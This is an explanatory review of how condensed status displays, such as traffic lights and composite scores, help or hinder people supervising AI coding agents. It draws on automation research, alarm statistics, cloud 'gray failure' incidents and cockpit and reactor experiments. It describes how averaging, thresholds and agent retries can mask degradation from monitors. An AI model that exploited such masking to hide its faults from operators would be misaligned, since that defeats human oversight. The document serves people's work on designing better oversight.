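# Aggregated status displays and automation transparency in the human oversight of AI agents

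## Status displays and the people who watch them

A status display is anything a person looks at to find out how an automated system is doing. Pilots and power-plant crews have used such displays for decades, and people who run AI agents now use them too. An AI agent uses a language model, the kind of software behind chatbots, to carry out a task over many steps with tools such as a web browser or a command line. An operator is a person who supervises an agent or other automated system and can step in. Most displays condense what the software measures into fewer signals, sometimes into a single light or score, and researchers have long studied how this affects the operator's judgement.

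Suppose one operator supervises twelve coding agents, each doing a different task on a company's software, such as fixing a bug or rewriting old tests. Her screen has a light for each agent. Green means normal work, amber means degradation (a loss of performance or reliability short of failure), and red means failure. Monitoring software sets each light by combining four measurements: the share of tests that pass, the share of the agent's commands that return errors, the time since the agent last made progress, and the money it has spent. One afternoon, the seventh light turns amber.

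She now knows that agent seven's combined measurements have crossed a preset threshold, but not which measurement changed. The agent may have started to break working code, or it may be fine and the test server is just slow today. She also can't tell whether the trouble began a minute ago or has been building for hours. The eleven agents with green lights may also have problems that none of the four measurements detect.

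An operator who sees a possible problem with one of her twelve agents can wait, read the trace (the step-by-step record of what the agent did) until she finds the problem, or intervene by stopping the agent, correcting it or taking over its task. If she waits and the agent is failing, she may spend the next day repairing the damage. While she reads the trace, she isn't watching the other eleven agents. If she stops an agent whose only problem was a slow server, she throws away good work.

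### From one light to many gauges

Her lights are an aggregated display, which combines several measurements of a system into fewer signs. The extreme case is a summary indicator, which is one light, score or label for a whole system. A component-level display instead shows each part or measurement separately, so the operator would see the four numbers behind agent seven's light.

The check-engine light in most drivers' cars is a summary indicator. The American Code of Federal Regulations requires a malfunction light in the driver's view that reads "Check Engine" or shows an engine symbol. The driver sees only this light, but the car's computer checks every component that can affect emissions and stores the details of any fault for the repair technician, according to TransportPolicy.net's *US: On Board Diagnostics*.

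Displays in nuclear control rooms cover more of the scale. *Safety Parameter Display System (SPDS)*, a chapter of the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's review plan, describes a summary display that helps the crew determine the plant's safety status in an emergency and judge whether they must act to protect the reactor core. A control room can also have more detailed displays alongside this summary. EPRI's *Advanced Control Room Alarm System*, guidance from the American power industry's research institute, lays out a hierarchy of alarms for the plant, its systems, and components and their parts, along with graphic displays that the crew can call up.

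Agent view, a screen that Anthropic added to its coding tool Claude Code as a research preview in May 2026, is a real counterpart to the twelve lights. Each agent has a row with an icon and a line of text. According to Anthropic's *Manage multiple agents with agent view*, yellow means that the agent is waiting for something only the user can provide, green that the task finished successfully, and red that it ended with an error. Yellow therefore differs from the amber in the example, because an agent at work has the same animated icon whether the work is going well or badly. Other parts of the display give even less detail. The terminal tab's title shows only the number of agents awaiting input and, according to Anthropic's *agent view* guide, the group headed "Completed" holds finished, failed and stopped sessions together. The user can see more by peeking at an agent's latest output or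 opening its full conversation.

Where a display falls on the scale depends on what one counts as the system. A row of twelve lights is a component-level display of the team of twelve, because the operator can see which agent is in trouble, but agent seven's light is a summary indicator of agent seven.

### Noticing trouble and acting on it

An operator who sees the amber light has detected a problem but has not diagnosed it, which would mean finding out what is wrong. A display can work well for detection and badly for diagnosis, as a car's "Check Engine" light does. American regulators evidently had this difference in mind when they required off-road engines to store fault codes that identify the faulty part "as uniquely as possible" (eCFR, the government's online edition of its rules). Masking, in which a display or control system hides a degradation or its cause from the operator, is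 worse. Without a diagnosis, an operator can sometimes still intervene by stopping the agent, but she can hardly correct it.

*Conceptual issues in the study of dynamic hazard warnings* (Meyer, 2004) separates compliance with a warning system from reliance on it. An operator complies when she acts on a signalled problem, for example by opening an agent's trace when its light turns amber. She relies on the display when she leaves an agent alone because its light is green. Either response can go wrong separately. If amber comes on at every slow server, she may stop responding to it. If green stays on through real trouble, her mistake is to do nothing, which is much harder to observe. *Measures of reliance and compliance in aided visual scanning* (Meyer, Wiczorek and Günzler) reports an experiment on how independent the two responses are. A study that counts only responses to alarms misses reliance,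 which may be the larger part of the operator's behaviour when agents run for hours under a green light.

Workload is the effort and attention that an operator's tasks demand of her. Situation awareness is her understanding of what is happening, what it means and what is likely to happen next. A summary indicator may lower workload, but an operator who reads only the indicator has less information from which to understand the situation.

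### Why supervising is hard

In *Ironies of Automation*, Bainbridge (1983), a psychologist writing mainly about industrial process plants, argued that watching a screen and stepping in when something goes wrong is far from the easy part of a job. She observed that designers automate the tasks they know how to automate and leave the operator with the rest, which in practice means monitoring the automation and taking over when it cannot handle a situation.

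Bainbridge cited vigilance studies showing that when very little happens, even a highly motivated person cannot monitor a source effectively for more than about half an hour. The machine must therefore raise an alarm. But then somebody has to notice when the alarm stops working, and nobody will watch for that if it has worked acceptably for months. Making operators keep a log, the classic remedy, doesn't solve the problem, because people can write down numbers without taking them in.

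Taking over is no easier. The skills needed to control a process manually and diagnose its faults fade without use, and operators tend to have to take over when something is wrong and they need more skill than usual. The operator also lacks what Bainbridge called "working storage", which is close to what later researchers call situation awareness. It consists more of the predictions and decisions a person has already made about the process than of raw readings, and it takes time to build. Operators who ran plants by hand might come in a quarter to half an hour before their shift to get a feel for what the process was doing. The operator in the example can spend that long on agent seven only by taking time away from the other eleven agents.

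There is also a difficulty of principle, which led Bainbridge to conclude that the monitor "has been given an impossible task." If a computer makes decisions faster than a person can and weighs more factors, the person cannot check in real time that it is following its rules, only whether the results look acceptable. If the computer has the job because human judgement wasn't good enough, it is unclear by what standard she would reject a decision.

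She also described how masking arises. An automatic controller counteracts changes in the variable it controls, so a growing fault may not show in that variable until the controller can no longer compensate. For example, if a heating system burns more and more fuel to keep a leaking room at twenty degrees, the thermometer reads twenty until the boiler reaches its limit. A coding agent that retries a failing command until it happens to succeed could similarly hide a fault if the display shows only the success. Bainbridge proposed that automatic systems monitor their own variables for unusual movement, and she wanted them to "fail obviously." She didn't think more warning lights would solve the problem, because a mass of flashing red lights confuses the operator.

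*Ironies of Automation* is an argument based on other people's studies and on observations of industrial plants from more than forty years ago, and some parts apply better to AI agents than others. Its concern about manual reflexes matters little for a person who supervises code. Time pressure is also often lower, and Bainbridge thought people could be impressive problem solvers when nobody hurried them. But the difficulty of checking decisions one could not have made oneself seems, if anything, more serious when software writes thousands of lines in an afternoon.

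### How trust guides reliance

An operator who cannot check everything has to leave some things unchecked. Lee and See (2004), in *Trust in automation*, reviewed the research on how people make that choice and gave trust a central part in it. They defined trust as an attitude: the expectation that a person or machine will help one reach one's goals when the outcome is uncertain and one stands to lose by it. Reliance is a behaviour. (Their use of the word is broader than Meyer's and covers the decision to use automation at all.)

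Lee and See write that trust "guides, but does not completely determine, reliance". Information about the automation shapes the operator's beliefs, which shape her trust. Trust then shapes her intention to rely on the automation, and she acts on that intention if circumstances allow. Workload, situation awareness and confidence in her own ability can all alter the result. For example, an operator may trust an automatic system but lack the time to switch it on. If an experiment's questionnaire shows that people trust a system more with a new display, that result does not establish that they rely on it differently, let alone more wisely.

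A status display should aim to calibrate trust rather than increase it. Calibration is the match between an operator's trust or confidence and the system's actual reliability. Overtrust can lead to misuse, in which people rely on automation where they shouldn't. Distrust can lead to disuse, as when workers in some paper mills rejected the automatic controllers installed for them. Lee and See added two finer measures, resolution and specificity. Resolution is how much trust changes when the system's capability changes. With poor resolution, a large drop in capability produces only a small drop in trust. Specificity is whether trust attaches to particular functions and moments or to the system as a whole over the long run. The operator of the twelve agents might sensibly trust agent seven to write tests but not to change the database. A single light for the whole agent doesn't help her make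 that distinction.

One result in the review suggests that suspicion alone does not make someone a good supervisor. Singh, Molloy and Parasuraman measured people's general tendency towards complacency about automation, then had them monitor an automated system of constant reliability. Those who scored high on complacency detected 53.4% of its failures, compared with 18.7% for those who scored low. Lee and See proposed that trusting people may be better at adjusting their trust to what the automation can do, but said that this explanation needed further study.

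Lee and See also sorted the information on which trust can rest into three kinds: performance (what the automation does and how reliably), process (how it works) and purpose (why its designers built it). A traffic-light display for an agent gives some information about performance and none about process or purpose. Older machines gave their operators more information. Lee and See quote a boiler operator from Shoshana Zuboff's work who used to judge the boiler by its sounds, by the colour of the fire and, like some of his colleagues, by smell. He felt uneasy once computerisation had removed him from those cues. An AI agent gives off no such physical cues, so apart from its trace and the code it produces, the operator has only what a designer decided to put on the screen.

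### Two opposite meanings of transparency

Putting more of this on the screen is usually called transparency, but the word can mislead. In *Towards a Deeper Understanding of Automation Transparency*, a report for the American nuclear industry, Skraaning, Jamieson and Joe (2020) found that it is used for two opposite design ideas. In research on human operators, it means seeing into the automation, including its goals, activities, inner workings and performance. In fields such as remote control and computer networking, it means seeing through the technology, which works so smoothly that the user no longer notices it. Andrada, Clowes and Smart, in *Varieties of transparency*, describe the same two senses, and an apparent tension between them, in debates about AI systems.

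Seeing-through design is often right. Electronic stability control in cars compensates for lost traction without alerting the driver, and Skraaning and his co-authors see little technical reason to make drivers follow how it works. The design goes badly wrong when the hidden function fails and people need to understand it immediately, as the pilots of two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft did. With seeing-through design, the twelve agents would have no lights and would simply deliver finished code. Seeing-into design would show each agent's plan, its reasons for the last step and the tests it keeps failing.

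From here on, "transparency" without a qualifier means making visible what automation is doing, why, and how well. An amber light provides very little transparency, because it gives only a rough indication of how well the automation is working and doesn't show what it is doing or why. But Skraaning and colleagues expect that showing everything would overload operators. Much of the research on how much information to add follows a model that sorts it into levels.

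The evidence needs to show whether condensed displays change how operators rely on a system and when they intervene, and whether the change is for the better. It also needs to show whether such displays hide the causes of a degradation, so that an operator sees an amber light but cannot work out what triggered it, or sees no warning at all. Most of the research comes from reactors, cockpits and laboratory tasks, so it is unclear how much of it applies to someone watching twelve AI agents write code.

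## What is lost when many signals become one

An amber light hides some information for purely arithmetic reasons. A designer who wants a single light for agent seven must choose a rule for turning several measurements into one, and every rule discards something. All numbers for the twelve agents from here on are illustrative and do not come from a real monitoring system.

### Rules for combining scores

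Suppose the monitoring software now runs five checks on each agent and scores each check from 0 (useless) to 1 (perfect). Designers commonly combine such scores in one of these ways:

- The mean adds the scores and divides by their number.
- A weighted sum multiplies each score by a weight before adding, so that some checks count for more. The weights add up to 1.
- The worst-value rule keeps only the lowest score.
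- The product multiplies all the scores together.
- A threshold rule keeps only the side of a cut-off on which a score falls. The designer can apply it to each score and count the failures, or apply it to a combined score to turn a number into green, amber or red.

Agent three scores 0.95 on four checks and 0.20 on the fifth, which measures whether it stays out of files it shouldn't change. Agent nine scores 0.80 on all five. Both average 0.80, so a display that shows only the average hides agent three's low score on the fifth check.

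| Rule | Agent three | Agent nine |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Weighted sum, file check weighted 0.40 | 0.65 | 0.80 |
| Weighted sum, file check weighted 0.05 | 0.91 | 0.80 |
| Worst value | 0.20 | 0.80 |
| Product | 0.16 | 0.33 |
| Number of scores below 0.5 | 1 | 0 |

The operator should treat these agents very differently. Agent nine is mediocre at everything, while agent three does good work but damages other people's files. A light based on the mean shows the same colour for both. The worst-value and product rules separate them clearly. A weighted sum does so only if the designer guessed in advance which check would matter. If the file check has a small weight, agent three even scores higher than agent nine.

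Statisticians who rank countries by a single score have the same problem, which they call compensability, in which a high value on one indicator makes up for a low value on another. The OECD's *Handbook on Constructing Composite Indicators* (2008) gives an example in which one country scores 21, 1, 1 and 1 on four indicators and another scores 6 on each. Both have an arithmetic mean of 6, but their geometric means (the fourth root of the product of the four scores) are 2.14 and 6. Raising one of the first country's low scores by a point increases its geometric mean by 19%, while the same improvement gains the second country only 4%. Scoring agents by geometric mean therefore gives their team more reason to repair the weakest part. Taking the root also removes a defect of the plain product, which shrinks as a designer adds checks. Twenty scores of 0.95 multiply to 0.36, hardly better than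 agent nine's product.

Weights are harder to set than they look because a weight in a weighted sum works as an exchange rate, though most people think of it as a measure of importance. If passing tests has a weight of 0.4 and low spending a weight of 0.1, an agent can offset a 0.1 drop in its test score with a 0.4 rise in its low-spending score, even if the designer wouldn't accept that trade. Checks that move together count the same problem twice. For example, a slow test server worsens both the error rate and the time since the agent last made progress. Adding scores also assumes that the effect of each one doesn't depend on the others. In the OECD handbook's counterexample, acidifying pollutants together harm plants more than the sum of their separate effects. Similarly, heavy spending by an agent may be fine while the work advances but alarming when it doesn't.

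A status colour set by a threshold doesn't show how far a score is from the cut-off. With a cut-off of 0.5, an agent's score can fall from 0.99 to 0.51 over an afternoon while its status stays green, even though the operator wants to catch this kind of degradation early.

Researchers who test AI agents also mostly report a mean, the share of tasks that an agent completes. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) objects that two agents can have the same mean even if one fails predictably on certain tasks and the other fails at random. An operator could keep those tasks away from the first agent but would have to check everything the second did. The paper proposes separate measures of consistency, robustness, predictability and the severity of failures.

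### The price of reacting to the worst score

The worst-value rule prevents strong parts from masking a weak one, but it also lets any single part set off a false alarm. Suppose a light turns red whenever any of an agent's five checks fails, and each check has an independent 2% chance of failing by mistake in each round. A healthy agent then shows a false red in 1 − 0.98<sup>5</sup>, or about 10%, of rounds. With twelve healthy agents there are sixty checks, and the chance that none fails by mistake is 0.98<sup>60</sup>, or about 30%. The operator therefore sees at least one false red in about 70% of rounds.

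She could ask for checks that raise fewer false alarms. To bring false reds down to 2% of rounds, each check would have to raise a false alarm only about once in 3,000 times, which usually means ignoring some small but real faults. Or she could have the light turn red only when two of an agent's checks fail. That cuts false reds to about 4.5% of rounds, but agent three's one terrible score wouldn't turn the light red.

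The 70% figure depends on the checks failing independently, which they often won't. One slow server can trip many checks together. False reds then occur in fewer rounds, but several agents turn red at once, and the operator may well mistake that for an emergency.

### Why most alarms can be false

Even a single good monitor can produce mostly false alarms if faults are rare. Suppose a fault is present in 1% of checks, and the monitor detects 95% of faults but raises a false alarm in 5% of the checks where nothing is wrong. In 10,000 checks, the 100 with faults produce 95 true alarms, and the 9,900 without faults produce 495 false ones. About 16% of the 590 alarms are true.

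Manzey, Gérard and Wiczorek (2014), in *Decision-making and response strategies in interaction with alarms*, call this share the positive predictive value of the alarm. The negative predictive value is the share of silences that are correct, here 9,405 out of 9,410, or 99.95%. They argue that an operator can learn these values from experience. She sees how often an alarm turns out to be true, but she cannot see the monitor's detection rate.

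Both values depend on how common faults are as well as on the monitor. If faults occurred in 10% of checks, 68% of the same monitor's alarms would be true. If the agents improved until faults occurred in only 0.1% of checks, fewer than 2% would be true. An alarm from an unchanged monitor therefore becomes less believable as the agents improve. *Alarm Effectiveness in Driver-centered Collision-Warning Systems* describes the same problem in cars, where collisions are so rare that only a small proportion of warnings precede a collision, even when the system is sensitive and has a low false-alarm rate.

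When only 16% of alarms are true, an operator has to open about six traces to find one fault. If she weighs effort against benefit, she should open the trace at every alarm if catching a fault is worth more than about six times the effort of reading a trace, and otherwise ignore them all. But people may instead match probabilities, responding to roughly the share of alarms that they believe to be true. An operator who chose that share at random would open about 95 of the 590 traces and find about 15 faults, missing some 80 that the monitor had correctly flagged. Manzey and colleagues set out to test which of these strategies people use.

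Both strategies assume that she can't check an alarm before acting on it. If she can, checking is a third choice, and the theory predicts that she will check most often when the alarm is as likely to be true as false, because she is most uncertain then. But she may not be able to check. Spain and Bliss note in *The Effects of Automation Expertise and System Confidence on Trust Behaviors* that operators rarely have access to the raw data behind a diagnostic aid.

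Green is right 99.95% of the time, so an operator who relies on it and leaves green agents alone will almost never be wrong, and she gets almost no practice at noticing the exceptions. Meyer proposed that compliance depends on false alarms and reliance on misses. If so, the 495 false alarms should weaken her response to amber without making her more watchful under green. The 99.95% figure also covers only the faults that the monitor looks for.

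### How retries hide a decline

A light can also stay green because the agent makes up for its failures. Suppose an agent may try each step up to five times, and each try succeeds independently with probability *p*. All five tries fail with probability (1 − *p*)<sup>5</sup>, so the agent completes 1 − (1 − *p*)<sup>5</sup> of its steps. It always makes a first try, then a second with probability 1 − *p*, a third with probability (1 − *p*)<sup>2</sup>, and so on, for a mean of [1 − (1 − *p*)<sup>5</sup>] / *p* tries per step.

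| Success per try | Steps completed | Mean tries per step | Twenty-step tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | about 100% | 1.11 | about 100% |
| 60% | 99% | 1.65 | 81% |
| 30% | 83% | 2.77 | 3% |

When success per try falls from 90% to 60%, the share of completed steps falls by only one percentage point. A further fall to 30% lowers it by sixteen points. The agent has therefore used up most of its margin before the displayed share changes much.

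When the error rate per try goes from 10% to 40%, the number of steps in fifty that fail at the first attempt rises from about five to about twenty. It is still more likely than not that none of the fifty runs out of tries, so an operator who sees only completed steps would see no change. A component-level display that included the error rate would show the full jump, but a mean of four scores would show only a quarter of it.

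The last column of the table shows how small losses multiply when a task needs twenty steps in a row. The decline to 60% leaves about one task in five unfinished, so compensation hides much less from an operator who counts finished tasks, although she has to wait for the tasks to end. The calculation also assumes that each try is independent of the others. An agent that has misunderstood a step will probably fail all five times, which makes the problem visible at once. Retries are best at hiding intermittent problems, such as a server that drops some requests.

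Bainbridge described the same masking in automatic controllers. She thought graceful degradation, in which performance declines gradually instead of collapsing, was a poor aim for computers. Engineers often praise it, but it makes failures harder for the person in charge to spot.

*Gray Failure* (Huang, Guo and colleagues, 2017) describes incidents at Azure, Microsoft's cloud service, in which users had problems while the system's own monitoring reported good health. It defines a gray failure as a case where at least one application observes that the system is unhealthy but the system's observer does not. In one type of incident, virtual machines (simulated computers that customers rent) had severe network trouble. The software that detects failures kept receiving their heartbeats, the regular signals that a machine is running, because these travelled by another route. The trouble therefore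 went unaddressed until a user complained.

In another incident, recovery hid the cause of the failure. A storage server was running out of capacity, but because of a reporting bug the manager did not detect this and kept sending it data. The server crashed, rebooted and looked healthy again, so the manager sent it more data. Eventually a detector took the server out of service. That pushed its load onto other servers, which failed in the same way until much of the service went down. Huang and colleagues see a common sequence in such cases. The system first suppresses minor faults, then users notice a decline that the monitor misses, and finally the system fails in a way everyone can see. They also warn that faulty parts can slowly accumulate until there are more than the system can tolerate, because nobody replaces a part whose failures never show.

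The paper recommends monitoring several dimensions of health, much as a doctor takes a patient's temperature and blood pressure as well as the pulse. In it, engineers describe incidents at their own company. These incidents establish that masking by compensation happens in large systems, but the engineers' claim that gray failure lies behind most cloud incidents rests on their experience, not a published count.

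### What knowing the cause is worth

Now suppose the operator does notice agent seven's amber light. Amber has two equally likely causes. The agent is either working from stale data or pursuing the wrong goal. She can refresh the data or stop the agent. Refreshing loses one hour of work if the data were stale but ten if the goal was wrong, because the agent carries on with the wrong task. Stopping loses four hours in either case.

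If she doesn't know the cause, she loses 5.5 hours on average by refreshing and 4 by stopping, so she should stop the agent. If she does know, she refreshes in the first case and stops in the second, and loses 2.5 hours on average. Knowing the cause therefore saves her an average of 1.5 hours each time amber comes on, so reading the trace to find it is worthwhile if it takes less time than that.

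Decision theorists call this quantity the value of information. Guo, Ustun and Hullman (2025), in *Explanations are a Means to an End*, define it as the best expected result anyone could achieve with a piece of information, minus the best anyone could achieve without it. For explanations of AI predictions, they divide the total value into what the explanation conveys by itself and what a person could still gain from the underlying data. In an example with medical records and chest X-rays, they estimated that the data could improve an ideal decision-maker's results by about 25%. Each of four common kinds of explanation alone supplied much less. The value still to be gained from the data is what an operator loses when she has only a summary, and for agent seven's amber light it is the 1.5 hours.

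The loss is sometimes small. If 95% of amber lights came from stale data, the operator would refresh every time, and knowing the cause would save her only 0.3 hours. If stopping an agent meant losing half an hour instead of four, she would stop it whatever the cause, and knowing the cause would save her no time. A display can therefore merge causes that have the same remedy without losing the operator any time in this decision.

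If the causes need different remedies, a designer might replace the amber light with two labels, one for each cause. Perfectly accurate labels would save 1.5 hours, but labels that are right 80% of the time save only 0.6. Labels that are right two-thirds of the time or less save nothing, because the operator does best to stop the agent whichever label appears.

### The case for a summary anyway

Guo and colleagues use a theorem of the statistician David Blackwell to prove that an explanation computed from certain data can't improve the decisions of an ideal reasoner who already has the data. The same is true of a status light for an ideal operator who has the measurements behind it, because the light contains no information that isn't in those measurements.

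As Guo and colleagues stress, real operators are not ideal reasoners. Anyone who offers people an explanation assumes that they don't extract everything from the raw data. The original display shows four measurements for each of twelve agents, or 48 numbers. Suppose the operator has two minutes and needs thirty seconds to judge one agent's four numbers, so she can judge four agents. If one agent is failing and she doesn't know which, her chance of finding it is one in three. Suppose each agent also has a light that turns amber for 95% of failures and for 5% of healthy agents. On average about one and a half lights are amber, she has time to read the numbers behind nearly all of them, and her chance of finding the failing agent rises to about 95%. The lights added no information, but they showed her where to look. Even Bainbridge, who worried about confusing displays of red lights, accepted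 that operators of a large plant need alarms to get to the right part of it quickly.

In that example the operator still uses the numbers, but an argument from economics implies that she might sometimes decide better if the designer withheld some of them. *Optimal Attention Management* (Lipnowski, Mathevet and Wei, 2020) describes a teacher who wants a student to do well in an exam. The right answer to each question is true, false or uncertain. The student replies with a number between −1 and 1 and loses marks according to the square of its distance from the right answer. He also wants good marks, but he dislikes the effort of learning, which the teacher does not take into account.

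In the model, the teacher can often do better than explaining everything and letting the student ignore what he likes. When attention takes him fairly little effort, she should present some of the true or false answers as uncertain. When it takes more, she should emphasise only the positive or only the negative side of some uncertain ones. This works because the student chooses which distinctions to learn. He learns one only if the difference it makes to his answer outweighs the effort, and he may put effort into distinctions that do little for his marks. By removing some distinctions, the teacher can get him to attend more to those that matter, which improves his answers, apart from any effort it saves him.

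In this model, withholding information can help only when there are at least three possible states, such as a working agent, one with stale data and one with the wrong goal. With only two, such as a working agent and a failing one, it never helps because there is only one distinction to learn. The model also assumes that the designer knows how likely each state is and how much effort attention takes for the operator. The best distortion depends on that effort, so a designer who misjudges it may distort the wrong thing. The theory therefore shows that a selective display could beat a complete one, but it gives little reason to think that a given traffic-light display does.

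### What each side predicts

These arguments lead to predictions that experiments could test. If lost detail is the main problem:

- Operators who see a light based on the mean will treat agents three and nine alike, while operators who see the five scores will not.
- Operators with a single light will choose the wrong remedy more often when the possible causes need different remedies, even if they notice trouble just as quickly. The difference should vanish when one remedy suits every cause.
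- When an agent retries failed steps, operators who see only completed steps will intervene later than those who also see the number of tries.
- As faults become rarer and the monitor stays the same, operators who can't check alarms will respond to a smaller share of them.

If scarce attention is the main problem:

- Operators with lights will find more failures than operators with separate measurements, and their advantage will grow with the number of agents and shrink as they get more time.
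- Lights that lead to the separate measurements will beat the measurements alone, most of all under time pressure.
- When operators must tell apart more than two conditions, leaving out some detail will sometimes improve their decisions. When there are only two, it won't.

Most of these predictions are compatible, since lights could help an operator find the failing agent and still leave her with the wrong remedy. The predictions conflict directly only about the effect of adding detail to a display that already has a light. The extra detail can't hurt an ideal operator, but it can hurt one who has to choose what to read. An experiment to test this would need to record which measurements people open, as well as what they decide.

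## Experiments comparing combined and separate displays

If the main problem with a summary indicator is that it hides detail, an operator who sees a single light should notice trouble but struggle to find its cause. A 1967 flight-simulator experiment came close to testing this prediction, with a pilot as the operator and an autopilot in place of an AI agent.

### One caution light or a panel of named faults

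In *Pilot Failure Detection Performance with Three Levels of Fault Warning Information*, Vreuls, Barnebey and colleagues (1968) studied how little warning information a pilot can manage with. Eighteen pilots, mostly from US airlines, each flew 39 landing approaches in a simulated Boeing jet. Something failed on every approach, and the pilots had one of three displays to help them. The simplest had only small mechanical flags that appeared when an instrument failed, and it gave no warning of autopilot failures. The second added a master caution light, a summary indicator for the whole cockpit, and half the pilots also had a separate light for the flags. The third, a component-level display, kept the caution light and added panels of labelled lights that named the failed part.

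The autopilot failed in two main ways. In a passive failure, it stopped controlling the aircraft's pitch (nose up or down) or roll (the tilt of the wings), and the plane flew on. In a "softover" failure, it slowly moved the controls when it shouldn't have. The pilot had to say whether pitch or roll had failed and disconnect the autopilot in that axis. The simulated monitor behind the lights never made a mistake but took five seconds to register a failure.

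| | Flags only | Caution light | Light and panels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passive autopilot failures missed, of 72 | 21 | 16 | 2 |
| Mean response time to passive failures | 15.7 s | 14.3 s | 8.4 s |
| Softover autopilot failures missed, of 72 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| Wrong responses to autopilot failures, of 144 | 5 | 5 | 2 |
| Instrument failures missed, of 216 | 30 | 21 | 9 |
| Wrong responses to instrument failures, of 216 | 55 | 42 | 29 |

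The monitor turned on the caution light for every passive failure, yet the pilots with only that light missed 16 out of 72. The experimenter counted a failure as missed if the pilot had not seen it within thirty seconds. A pilot who saw the light but was still looking for the fault when the time ran out would probably have counted as missing it, so some of the 16 may have been failures to diagnose the fault rather than to notice the light.

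The response times suggest the same. After the monitor's five seconds, pilots took about nine more seconds to disconnect the failed axis with the caution light alone, but only about three and a half with the panels. Vreuls and colleagues wrote that pilots learned from the light only that they should "worry." In landing failures, which began no higher than 450 feet, the aircraft lost 144 feet of height before pilots with the light alone responded and 80 feet before pilots with the panels did.

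The display made almost no difference to how pilots handled softover failures. They responded in about seven seconds whichever display they had, and missed only five of 216 failures, because they could see the controls or the aircraft doing something odd. The panels helped most with passive failures, which were the hardest to see without them because pilots had to notice that the autopilot was not doing something it should.

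In this experiment, the caution light alone reduced missed passive failures only from 21 to 16, which Vreuls and colleagues did not consider a meaningful improvement. Every pilot also flew the approaches without warnings first, so practice could explain the change. Gawron (2019) gives a different impression in *Is Something Wrong?*, a review published by the American research organisation MITRE. She writes that misses decreased when pilots had a caution light, and doesn't mention the panels.

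Gawron also reports that some pilots named the wrong axis, disconnected the wrong axis or switched off the whole autopilot. These mistakes occurred with all three displays: five times with flags only, five with the caution light and two with the panels. Most involved passive failures in roll, which pilots confused with a faulty gyroscope. There were too few mistakes to confirm the prediction that a single light leads people to choose the wrong remedy more often. However, pilots with a single light did take longer to find the right remedy, and often didn't find it in time.

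The comparison between the light and the panels is fairer than the comparison with no warnings, because half the pilots used the light first and half used the panels first. But on the panels, the red light for a failed axis was also the button that disconnected that axis, so a pilot could respond correctly by pressing whatever was red. The drop from 16 misses to two therefore reflects both knowing the cause and having the disconnect button in the warning light. Wind conditions also differed between the displays.

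### When the detail is confusing too

The instrument failures show a weakness of component-level displays. With the panels, pilots missed nine of 216 instrument failures but responded wrongly to 29. Some of these responses were overcautious, such as abandoning a landing that the rules of the experiment allowed. One problem was that a single fault could turn on several lights. When a gyroscope failed, its own light came on, but so did the light for the flight director, the instrument that showed the pilot how to steer, because it depended on the gyroscope. The two lights were equally bright, so pilots had to read both and work out which fault was the cause. Sixteen of the 22 pilots who gave opinions, including four from the rehearsals, disliked the warning system. They found it too complex, with too many lights. The operator of the twelve agents could have the same problem if one slow server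 worsened several of agent seven's measurements at once.

A display can spare people this work by identifying the cause, but this can lead to more errors. Gawron describes an experiment by Kerstholt and Passenier (2000) in which thirty maritime students dealt with faults in a ship's systems. Some had to enter readings from the affected subsystems before the support system gave advice, while for others it diagnosed the problem automatically. The advice was the same, but students with the automatic diagnosis took more incorrect actions. When the experimenters later removed both systems, the students who had entered readings solved problems in a more structured way. A light that identifies the fault may therefore speed up the immediate response but give the operator less practice for faults the designer didn't foresee.

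Vreuls and colleagues also tested whether pilots notice a failure when the only warning is a light that does not come on. The autopilot was supposed to begin the flare, raising the nose for landing, at fifty feet, and a light normally confirmed this. On 54 approaches the flare did not begin and the light stayed off. The pilots missed 37 of these failures (69%). Someone watching coding agents on a screen that shows only completed milestones would similarly have to remember which milestone was due and notice that it was missing.

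Slow faults are hard to notice even without such a display. In a study by Beringer and Harris (1997), also in Gawron's review, 24 pilots took one to five seconds to respond to or recognise a runaway roll, but 13 to 263 seconds for a slowly drifting attitude indicator, which shows whether the plane is level. A degradation is more like the slow drift than the runaway roll.

### Several variables drawn as one shape

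A designer can combine measurements without discarding any of them. Suppose agent seven's four measurements are plotted on four spokes around a centre, with lines joining the points. If the designer scales the spokes so that normal values are the same distance from the centre, a healthy agent appears as a diamond, and one bad measurement moves a corner out of place. The operator can see at a glance that the shape is lopsided and can still read each measurement. Researchers call this a configural display. The diamond is its emergent feature, a pattern that no single measurement has.

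According to Wickens and Carswell's proximity compatibility principle (1995), a display should place pieces of information close together when a task requires people to combine them, for instance by drawing them as parts of one object. A piece that people need to focus on alone is better kept separate, because nearby information interferes. By this principle, the diamond suits the question "Is agent seven working normally?" better than "How much has agent seven spent?"

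Shapes may help with diagnosis as well as detection, because diagnosis also often depends on a combination of readings. If the error rate rises while the share of passing tests stays the same, the server is a more likely cause than the agent's code. An operator might recognise this pattern from a familiar lopsided diamond, but a single amber light can't show it.

Moray and colleagues (1993) tested a much larger shape for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC). It showed readings from 35 sensors in a nuclear plant as one curve, based on the cycle by which a power station turns heat into work. They compared it with ordinary linear gauges, and with the same gauges plus a graph of pressure against temperature. Undergraduates, graduate students and professional operators watched recordings of nine simulated plant disturbances, including a loss of coolant. According to the NRC's *Managing the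 Effects of Degraded Digital Instrumentation and Control Conditions*, the results suggested that the curve improved both detection and diagnosis in all three groups. This study supports combined displays more strongly than the caution-light experiment counts against them, partly because the curve preserved relations between readings that a single light leaves out. But the participants only watched recordings, so the study didn't measure whether they would have intervened at the right time.

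### What one failed sensor does

Two of the nine disturbances were sensor failures that occurred while the plant was in a normal state. In one, a pressure sensor dropped to zero, and in the other, a level sensor drifted down to zero. A failed sensor made one gauge reading wrong and left the other 34 usable, but it distorted the curve on the combined display into a shape with no physical meaning. Moray and colleagues thought operators would find this curve extremely difficult to use.

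Such a display might still be good for detection, since so strange a curve would be hard to overlook, but it makes it difficult to tell whether the plant or a sensor has failed. Moray and colleagues noted that the sensor failures changed how participants behaved and understood the display. As NRC points out, however, they did not separately analyse how the failures affected performance, so how much worse people did with the distorted curve has not been measured.

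In a later study at the Halden Reactor Project in Norway, two professional control-room crews each handled five simulated accidents, four of them with missing or incorrect readings. The crews detected the bad readings in most scenarios. Typically someone pointed out a suspicious reading to the whole crew, who then checked it against other indicators. Sometimes they opened a valve or did something else that should have changed the reading, and saw that it stayed the same. Bad readings confused the crews at first, slowed them down and led them to use wrong procedures. The operators also trusted the display less when readings were wrong than when they were missing. Two crews are too few for statistics, but both ways of checking depended on access to separate readings, which a crew with only a combined score would not have had.

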